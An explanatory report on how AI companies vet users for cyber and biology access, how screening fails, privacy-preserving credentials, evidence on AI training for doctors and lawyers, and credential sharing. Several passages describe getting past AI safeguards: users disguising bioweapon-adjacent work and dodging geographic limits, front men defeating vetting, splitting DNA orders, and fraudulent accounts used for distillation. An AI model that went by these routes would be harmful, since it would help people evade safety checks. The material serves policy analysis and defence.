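An individual who wants Defense Access shows a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation does the same and also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the work, and organisations attest that they have certain security controls.

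The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. A testing firm needs one strong proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company that tests its own systems must show that it has a security programme, for instance with an audit certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All applicants must attest that they run background checks.

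For Specialized Access, applicants must show that they are allowed to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A firm that works for clients needs a second approval. Anthropic doesn't yet approve any product that lets the firm's customers write their own instructions to the model, because it would know nothing about those customers.

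### OpenAI's Daybreak

Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of OpenAI's Daybreak security products, has two tiers. Adults can apply on their own for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attacks. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. The GPT-6 Cyber model needs a further approval on top of Red.

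OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published before the company introduced these tiers, gives an example of how access changes the response. A user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a scanner that detects the flaw. For a verified user, the same model writes the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asks to run the attack against a live web address, GPT-5.5 declines even with verified access, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tests it on the local server.

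A request to attack a live system contains an address but no evidence that the user owns the system, so OpenAI has to rely on what it already knows about the customer. The company wrote that it could widen access responsibly only by becoming more certain about who the user is, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission.

Individuals prove their identity through Persona, an outside verification company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, the "know your customer" checks that banks use, and signals such as the state of the applicant's device. Organisations may go through a separate review, in which OpenAI can ask about their security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity generally, which is a measure of usefulness and gives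 little information about danger.

Anthropic lists the documents it accepts for its higher tiers, so a rejected firm can at least guess what was missing. OpenAI describes the factors it weighs but leaves more to its own discretion.

### Access for biologists

*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, one of OpenAI's two schemes for biology, lets vetted organisations use its general models for work that the safeguards might otherwise obstruct. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply for their organisation, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Vaccine design, for example, would easily fit the mission of a university hospital but not that of a property company.

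The other scheme covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reading literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier for frontier work. The Research tier has more capable models and different safeguards. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, who have passed a harder review. Institutions with a business agreement and laboratories at US universities may apply, but individuals may not. A university email address isn't enough, because approval of one department doesn't cover another.

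Anthropic's cyber credential leaves its biology safeguards in place. By late August 2026 the company was setting up a separate biology programme with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a verified head of an academic or non-profit laboratory can already get a team plan and add the laboratory's researchers. That plan is mainly about cost and usage.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions AI models refuse, recommends dividing dangerous material more finely. Companies would remove one class from training data and refuse nearly everyone's questions about it. They would answer questions about another class from verified scientists whose institution oversees them, but would still restrict answers about the most dangerous pathogens. *BioTIER* noted in July that nobody had systematically deployed such verification for AI biosecurity. OpenAI's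 schemes are a start, but they are one company's rules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, found no binding rules on verifying who may use the models.

### Six things a company might want to know

A check can establish some facts about a user much better than others.

| | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, cyber | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks the applicant | Checks individuals; may review organisations separately | Checks the applicant |
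| Affiliation | Checks business details | Reviews the organisation | Checks affiliation and authority to apply |
| Competence | Asks for certificates or past work at Red Team level; accepts a description for Defense | Asks about security capabilities | Looks at the institution's purpose |
| Past conduct | Accepts an attestation that the employer runs background checks | Runs "know your customer" checks on individuals | Accepts a warranty about misconduct policies and staff controls |
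| Authorisation for a task | Mostly accepts confirmation, sometimes with a redacted contract | Accepts the user's agreement to the rules | Accepts a warranty |
| Intention | Cannot know | Cannot know | Cannot know |

The evidence is best for identity and affiliation because governments keep records of both, but AI companies still know most about the person who fills in the form. At an organisation with Red Team Access, an administrator chooses which members of the named team to add, and Anthropic relies on the employer to have checked them.

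Certificates are decent evidence of competence. Anthropic accepts the Offensive Security Certified Professional, for example, which requires candidates to break into a set of test machines within a time limit. The exam doesn't test honesty, so a skilled criminal could pass it.

Past conduct is a weak point. A police force that issues a gun permit searches criminal records itself, whereas Anthropic asks Red Team customers to confirm that the checks are done. This spares the company from handling thousands of employees' records, and employers are better placed to ask former managers about a candidate. But the result depends on how carefully employers check. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for falsely confirming the checks, but only if it finds out.

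A tester's authorisation changes from one job to the next. A contract may let a tester attack a bank's website until Friday, but not its payroll system. A contract from last spring shows that the testing firm does real work for clients, but not that this week's target has agreed to a test. For a stronger check, the AI company could ask the owner of each target to confirm the test, or ask the tester to place a code on the website, as some online services do to verify who controls a domain. A code would work for a public website but would be harder to use on a factory's internal network, and clients might not want an AI company to know which of their systems are being tested.

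A signed attestation reduces the supplier's blame only if the supplier had good reason to rely on it, as in the fumigant example. A supplier has more reason to rely on a signature from a bank with regulators and a reputation to lose than on one from an unknown firm, so Anthropic has good reason to ask small firms for more documents.

### Why the companies keep watching

A credential can verify a user's identity, degree and employer, but not what they plan to do. An honest tester and a thief may have the same degree and employer, and may ask the model for the same thing. Anthropic's rules ban "any request with stated malicious intent", but that catches only people who admit their intent.

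A credential also can't establish what its holder will want after the check. Suppose a hospital gives a reliable analyst access to an AI system in April and dismisses her in June. If the hospital forgets to revoke her access, she can still use the system, even if she now holds a grudge. Someone could also bribe or threaten her.

Companies therefore judge people partly by what they do. Anthropic blocked several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which summarised a report in *The New York Times*. The users had got around geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a deadly pathogen, but it could see the concealment and acted on that.

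Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in its cyber programme unless an organisation has an exemption. By default, it also requires human review of the cases its automatic systems flag, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI's biology customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund.

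*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better AI than attackers get, proposed much the same combination of identity checks, limits on what each user can make a model do, and monitoring. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that it also relies on its other safeguards.

### Screening 100,000 applicants

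Suppose 100,000 people apply to a verified access programme and 100 of them are malicious. The check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and refuses 5% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Refused | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Admitted | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

The malicious share falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 users, but the company refuses about 55 honest people for every malicious one it stops. Whether that is worth it depends on what the ten malicious people who still get access could do. Refusing 4,995 honest people may be the larger loss if each of the ten could deface a few websites, but ten is far too many if any one of them could start an epidemic.

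The 90% figure assumes that malicious people apply as themselves and get access only if they are approved. Organised attackers can share an account instead. Suppose the 100 belong to ten groups of ten, and each group needs only one account. Each member has a 10% chance of getting through, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average, six or seven of the ten groups would get in, although the check still stops 90% of the individuals.

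A sensible group, though, would send only a member with a clean record and a genuine job, or recruit an outsider who had both. If the check can't tell this person from an honest applicant, he has a 95% chance of passing. Nine or ten of the groups then get in, and the check stops about one threat in twenty instead of nine in ten.

Requiring good evidence can make it harder to get a credential by lying. A criminal can invent a job description in a minute, but needs a year to obtain a year-old company registration and to find clients who will vouch for the firm's recent work. Such requirements probably discourage casual criminals, but an intelligence service can wait or use a real company.

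Monitoring works better against a well-chosen front man, because he still has to ask the model for what his group wants. Suppose the company later flags eight of the ten malicious users from the original example, along with one honest user in 1,000, or about 95 people. Roughly one flagged account in thirteen would be malicious, compared with fewer than one in fifty of the applicants refused at the start. The company could then have a person review each case. These rates are invented, and real attackers would try to make their requests look like a tester's.

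None of this helps much if a single misuse would be catastrophic. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes granting access to the strongest systems based on legitimate need, with identity checks, logs and revocation, so that somebody is accountable for every use. But it also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whoever the users are.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

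An applicant who sends a passport to show that she is a real person also reveals her birthday, nationality and face. Cryptography can let her show that she is a real person without revealing the rest.

Suppose a professional body wants to let Maria prove that she holds its certificate in penetration testing. It adds a long random number to each fact about her (name, date of birth, certificate) and puts each result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that nobody can turn back into the text. The body signs the list of strings and gives it to Maria with the facts and the random numbers.

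When an AI company asks about her certificate, Maria sends the signed list, the fact that she holds the certificate, and the random number that goes with that fact. The company applies the same function to the fact and the number, finds the resulting string on the list, and checks the signature. It can't read her name or date of birth. Without the random numbers, the company could work out her birthday by trying every date until one matched.

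With this method, Maria shows the same signed list to every company, so two companies that compared records could tell that they had the same customer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. It is a mathematical procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Maria can use it to prove that she has a validly signed list with a certificate on it, without showing the list.

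Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed credentials that prove an account belongs to a real person and not an AI. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, and the person would appear under a different pseudonym at each online service. Neither the services nor the issuer could connect the pseudonyms. To enforce the one-credential limit, the issuer needs to recognise a person who comes back for a second. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such systems for ordinary users, describes one that scans the iris.

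The European Union has gone furthest towards putting a general version into public use. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a voluntary phone app that can hold proof of identity, driving licences and professional qualifications, and its owner can choose which facts to share. The regulation requires wallets to allow this selective sharing but only encourages member states to adopt zero-knowledge proofs, so how well the wallets prevent tracking will depend on their design.

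Such a wallet would be a good way to prove several of the facts AI companies check, especially age, affiliation and professional certificates. For now, Anthropic asks for the physical identity document.

Proof that a user is a person would do little to screen out malicious users, since they are people too. But if everyone has only one credential, and it always produces the same pseudonym at the same company, a banned user can't come back under a new one. The company can't identify pseudonymous users, however. If one attacks a hospital, the company can close the account but has no name to give the police. A scheme could let a trusted third party identify a user under a court order, but everyone's privacy would then depend on that third party.

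### Broad access or a chosen few

In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI argues that access should reach defenders broadly but grow with trust and safeguards. It notes that some organisations have no security team on duty when news of an incident comes out on a Friday night. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), OpenAI later described expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. That paper adds that if only a few organisations can run a model, outsiders can't measure how often it raises false alarms or how good its repairs are.

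The argument for limiting access to a small group is that a company can get to know fifty organisations in a way it can't know 50,000 people. Fewer accounts also mean fewer chances for a malicious user to get access, and fixing a few widely used programs protects everyone who runs them. Anthropic took this approach when it gave its early Mythos model to a vetted set of institutions.

*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) objects to how the participants were chosen. They were American technology firms, allied governments and European standards bodies, with no African organisation among them. No African government could change that, because a private company in the United States made the decision. The paper warns that once equivalent models spread, which the builders expected within six to twelve months, attackers could be the first to benefit and poorly funded defenders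 would still be unprepared.

By October Anthropic had included newer Mythos models in all three tiers of its programme, including the one open to individuals, which answers part of the complaint. But the company still decides who gets in. The US government also takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, so a foreign bank that wants to use it to test its own transfer system needs approval through a process involving another country's government.

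The better policy depends on how much harm one malicious user could do. Broad access makes sense for confirming reported flaws, where there are many honest users and each account adds modest danger. Narrow access makes more sense for attacks on power grids. Both companies have moved towards this arrangement with their tiers.

A private certifier raises problems under either policy. LaFollette defended licences partly on the grounds that rejected applicants could try again and appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported that OpenAI had refused him access although he had passed the identity check. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that there were no retries or appeals. According to OpenAI's newer help page,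 *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak*, some applicants may get another attempt, but support staff still can't overrule a refusal or describe the checks behind it.

Explaining a refusal would teach attackers what to change, but without an explanation an honest applicant can't correct a mistake. OpenAI admitted to a technical error in its verification process, withdrew access from the individual accounts affected and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. The scheme also excludes whole regions, where even honest and skilled testers can't qualify.

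Security workers have particular reasons to worry about privacy. They may have to let the company keep their requests to the model as well as their identity documents. Those requests can describe flaws that their employers haven't fixed yet, which a thief who stole the records could use to break in. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. That would reduce the risk for large customers, but an independent researcher would probably still have to trust the company.

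### Models that need no account

These checks don't cover models whose developers have published the model files, known as weights. Anyone can run such a model without an account and retrain it to refuse less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore argues that the decision to release the weights determines whether anyone can enforce later safeguards. It notes that the European Union partly exempts openly released models from its rules on general-purpose AI.

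The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that downloadable models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap holds, a hacking ability that a company restricts to verified users in January may be available to anyone by July or August.

The credential still matters during those months, because defenders can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. It also matters for the newest closed models, which stay ahead. But a programme that is slow to admit defenders shortens the head start it is meant to give them.

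Where months aren't enough, as with biological weapons, somebody else has to check the user at a later step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives companies that make DNA to order the task of verifying customers and screening the sequences they request. These companies can refuse an order regardless of which AI model the customer used to design it. Customers can evade this screening too, by splitting an order into fragments or having an AI redesign the sequence.

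## Do training and professional licences make people safer users of AI?

AI companies check their customers mainly to keep out people who mean harm. Those checks can't help an honest user who believes a wrong answer, such as a doctor who accepts a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis. A certificate of competence might prevent such mistakes, and the proposed "AI driver's licence" relied on a short course and an exam to do so. In 2025 researchers tested physicians in Pakistan who had taken a longer course, and a chatbot's wrong advice still misled many of them.

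### A trial of trained physicians

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured how far physicians accept a machine's output when their own judgment should overrule it. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what AI language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources, but they didn't have to. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to see the model's real recommendations and half to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

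| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the harm from the wrong advice, because both groups had sound advice on three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the misled physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

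The trial can't show that the course was useless, because everybody took it, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. Researchers would need four groups to test this, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered scores by 30 points among untrained physicians and 14 among trained ones, the course would have cut the damage by about half. If scores fell by 14 points in both groups, the course would not have reduced the damage.

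*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they get AI-literacy training. But such training could raise average scores by persuading doctors to use the tool more, without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

### Who resists bad advice

There is better evidence that experience in the underlying work helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays for signs of cancer. They thought the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

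| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so an ordinary exam might not have shown a difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half the ratings wrong.

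A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared radiology trainees at two levels and found a much larger benefit from seniority, with an odds ratio of 0.09. At that ratio, if a junior trainee had a 50% chance of following bad advice, a senior trainee would have about an 8% chance. The study used written descriptions instead of images and included only about 20 trainees, so the true benefit may be much smaller.

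Having people check the AI's answers may be a useful alternative to training, depending on what they check them against. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the sources that the AI cited supported its answers. When a source seemed to support the answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But physicians resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when a source seemed to support it, compared with 92% otherwise. Supportive sources were not assigned at random, so the wrong answers that came with them may have been more plausible anyway. Still, a doctor who checks the source can become more confident in a mistake.

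Another check is to have doctors reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither group reliably did better than the AI alone, so it isn't clear how much the doctors' checking added.

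How often the AI is wrong matters at least as much as who uses it. In a trial with pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3% (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026)). The researchers attributed lost accuracy to pathologists adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 readings.

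Suppose doctors are right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong, and a course raises the 45% to 60%.

| How often the AI is wrong | Accuracy without the course | Accuracy with the course | Extra correct diagnoses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.5% | 81.0% | 45 |
| 2% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 3 |

The same course does a fifteenth as much good with the better model. Correcting three diagnoses in a thousand may still justify it if they are missed cancers. But users who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, much as pilots lose flying skills while watching an autopilot.

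### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers are a useful test of whether a licence prevents such errors. They must qualify before they can practise, and in American courts they certify, by signing a filing, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. They can also check a citation by looking up the case, which is far easier than checking a medical diagnosis.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had stood by the cases after the other side objected, and had filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

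Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases* since 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

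Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The worldwide quarterly total may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half of the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Delay may also explain some of it, since a case enters the database only after a court has ruled on it.

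Errors may also have become harder to spot. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Anyone can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the brief's argument.

### Why the count is not an error rate

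Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs written with AI in one year, 10% contain an invented case, and courts catch a tenth of those, which adds 10 entries to the database. The next year lawyers file 20,000 such briefs and only 2% contain an invented case, but courts are now alert to the problem and catch half. The database gains 200 entries, even though the error rate has fallen by four-fifths.

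The use of AI in legal work has grown. Hicks (2026) cites a survey in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawsuits filed without a lawyer in US federal courts have nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*.

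The split between lawyers and everybody else doesn't show whether licensed people are safer users either. Lawyers may have fewer entries because they check more carefully, file fewer briefs with AI, or are caught less often by opponents. The database does show that hundreds of licensed people broke a basic duty they all knew about and could be penalised for breaking.

### What courts do to lawyers

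Penalties are usually modest. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a monetary penalty, which could be a fine or the other side's legal fees. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Some judges go much further, including one who ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise (UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*).

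New York judges treat people without a law licence more leniently than lawyers for the same AI mistakes and have not been imposing large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). This is some evidence that people with a credential get more of the blame in practice, though judges may also be lenient with people who have little money.

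Judges sometimes order training as part of the remedy. One fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal work (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). Such a course would have been pointless for a lawyer who came before a Delaware judge.

In January 2026 this lawyer filed a brief containing false quotations and invented statements of law. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the AI search tool he used on the brief. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, but he did not verify them himself before filing. When the other side pointed out the errors, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions.

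In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Judge Will (2026) wrote in July that a lawyer can't hand the duty to verify to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. The court's rules normally make a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. But this firm had a written AI policy, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. The judge later treated those safeguards as exceptional circumstances and excused the firm. The lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself. She didn't order him to take a class, because he had already taken several and led the firm's training.

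The training didn't prevent this error, but it helped move the responsibility from the firm to one man. There is a good argument for the ruling, since firms have more reason to train people if courts give them credit for it. But the ruling also lets a firm benefit from a course whether or not the course works. We can't tell from one bad brief whether this course worked, because nobody knows how many mistakes the other employees avoided.

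### What European employers must do

The European Union makes organisations responsible for their staff's competence with AI instead of requiring users to hold a certificate. Article 4 of its AI Act covers companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them in their work. The original text required them to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (Springlex, *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024).

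The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, weakened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the law.

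Article 26 requires more, but only of organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The 2026 law kept this wording but postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

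Neither article requires an exam or a licence. An employer could probably satisfy Article 4 with a course like the one the Pakistani physicians took. Article 26 is the stronger rule because it also covers authority, and a competent person can prevent little if the organisation ignores her. According to the US government, Walmart ignored its pharmacists when they refused to fill suspicious prescriptions.

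### What an AI exam could test

On this evidence, a certificate from a short course would show little more than that its holder has heard the warnings about AI. A hospital deciding whether to trust a doctor with a chatbot would probably learn more from her experience in her own specialty. But the evidence doesn't justify giving up on training, because neither the physicians' trial nor the lawyers' record compares trained people with similar untrained ones.

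An AI exam also goes out of date faster than most. The chemistry behind Johnson's refrigerant certificate hasn't changed, but a lawyer who learned in 2023 to check that every cited case exists would have missed the false descriptions of real cases in the Delaware brief. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT, and that GPT-5.1, since superseded, invented them more often than the best 2024 version of GPT-4o. Habits such as opening the source and reading it should stay useful longer than knowledge of one model's weaknesses.

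Aviation deals with change by requiring American pilots to qualify separately on each type of large jet and to fly with an instructor for a review every two years. If hospitals repeated a 20-hour course for every important new AI model, and three came out a year, a hospital with 1,000 clinical staff would need 60,000 hours of staff time annually, the full-time work of more than 30 people.

A cheaper option is to slip wrong AI answers into people's ordinary work and see who notices. Some airports already test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that occasionally show a weapon that isn't in the bag. A hospital would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it. It would also need to measure how often people accept good advice, since somebody who rejected everything would catch every error but get no benefit from the tool.

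Software can also do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs to which they had added errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but judging by its overall score, only about four in ten of the errors it flagged were real. A lawyer would still have to check each one, though newer models may do better.

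Short tests are unreliable as well. Suppose an exam contains ten pieces of wrong advice and candidates must reject at least seven to pass. Someone who rejects wrong advice 60% of the time has about a 38% chance of passing, and someone who rejects it 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of failing. Results gathered over months of ordinary work would be more accurate, but by then the hospital might have switched to a different AI model.

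## How well do credentials resist sharing, resale and theft?

A gun permit, a flight test and an AI company's review of a security tester all rest on the assumption that the person using a credential is the person who earned it. Sharing, resale and theft can all make that assumption false.

| Route | What happens | The holder's part |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | The holder lets a colleague or friend use the credential | Willing |
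| Renting or resale | The holder does the same for money | Willing |
| Substitution | Someone else takes the exam or identity check in the holder's name | Usually willing |
| Purchase for another | An approved buyer keeps the credential and hands over the tool | Willing |
| Theft | A stranger takes a password, a login key or a card | Victim |
| Insider misuse | Someone at an approved organisation uses its access for their own ends | The organisation is the victim |

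Defences against theft protect honest holders from strangers, so they do little when the holder is helping.

### Guns bought for someone else

In a straw purchase, the buyer passes the dealer's background check, signs a form saying the gun is for them, and then gives it to someone else. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) surveyed its agents about 9,708 closed trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021. According to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*, agents identified how the guns reached the illegal market in 8,373 cases. Straw purchasers were involved in 3,305 of those 8,373 cases (39.5%) and supplied about 37,700 guns.

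Dealers themselves were trafficking in only 136 cases, so in most straw purchases the dealer had probably run the check properly, but on the wrong person. Among the 9,221 traffickers of all kinds whose background the agents knew, 37% had no known criminal activity, and a search of criminal records finds nothing on such people. The guns often ended up with people the check is meant to stop. Of the cases with information on the recipients, 60% involved convicted felons.

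ATF's figures cover the cases it investigated, so they don't measure what share of all gun sales are straw purchases. Agents may also find straw purchases more easily than private sales because dealers keep records.

### Borrowed passwords in hospitals

Hospital staff often share logins, usually to get their work done. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues asked Israeli medical staff whether a colleague had ever given them a password for patient records (*Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, 2017). They asked about receiving a password because people might not admit to giving one away. Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) said yes, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses.

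The true rate could be much lower. The researchers sent the survey to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups, where they estimate about 2,500 people saw it. If none of the people who ignored it had ever used a colleague's password, the rate would be about 9%. The question also covered respondents' whole careers, so the survey can't show how many logins people were sharing at any one time.

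The reasons people gave are more useful than the rate. Among students, 77% said they needed the system for their duties but had no account, compared with 28% of working staff. Many also said their own account didn't let them do what their job required.

Sharing appears less common in interviews than in anonymous surveys, perhaps because people are more willing to admit it anonymously. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most of the hospital staff interviewed denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. Staff blamed a lack of time or nearby computers.

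### Substitutes at driving tests

In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency compares each learner's face with their photo ID. In the year to September 2025 it recorded 1,084 cases of impersonation at theory tests and 647 at practical tests, according to The Independent's *The bizarre ways learners are cheating on driving tests as cases spike*. The Department for Transport counted 692,000 car theory tests and 449,000 practical tests in one quarter of 2024. At that rate, the agency detected an impersonator in roughly one test in 2,600.

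That rate covers only the attempts that the agency noticed. Cheating of all kinds rose by 47% in a year, to 2,844 cases, and the agency attributed the rise to both more cheating and better detection. The count could therefore rise even if fewer impersonators were getting a licence for somebody else. The number of impersonators who passed undetected is unknown, and those are the cases that put untested drivers on the road.

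### Shared delivery accounts

Riders for Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat in the UK can register a substitute to work in their place. Some instead let people the companies have never checked deliver under their names. Fortune (2024) linked the practice to the death of a 17-year-old boy and to a rider who bit off a customer's thumb. The companies did not know who was making the deliveries in those cases, though the cases don't show that a checked rider would have behaved better.

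The three companies took action on thousands of accounts in the year to June 2025, but ministers said that abuse was continuing, according to the UK Home Office's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*. The companies then agreed to check riders' faces more often, and Just Eat moved from monthly to daily checks. The Home Office didn't estimate how many accounts are shared, so it is unclear whether the companies acted on most of them or only a small share. Officers arrested 171 riders in one week of November 2025, according to GB News, but the arrests were for illegal working, so they don't show how common account sharing is.

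### Fraudulent and unauthorised AI accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through these accounts. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbade these customers to distill Claude. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

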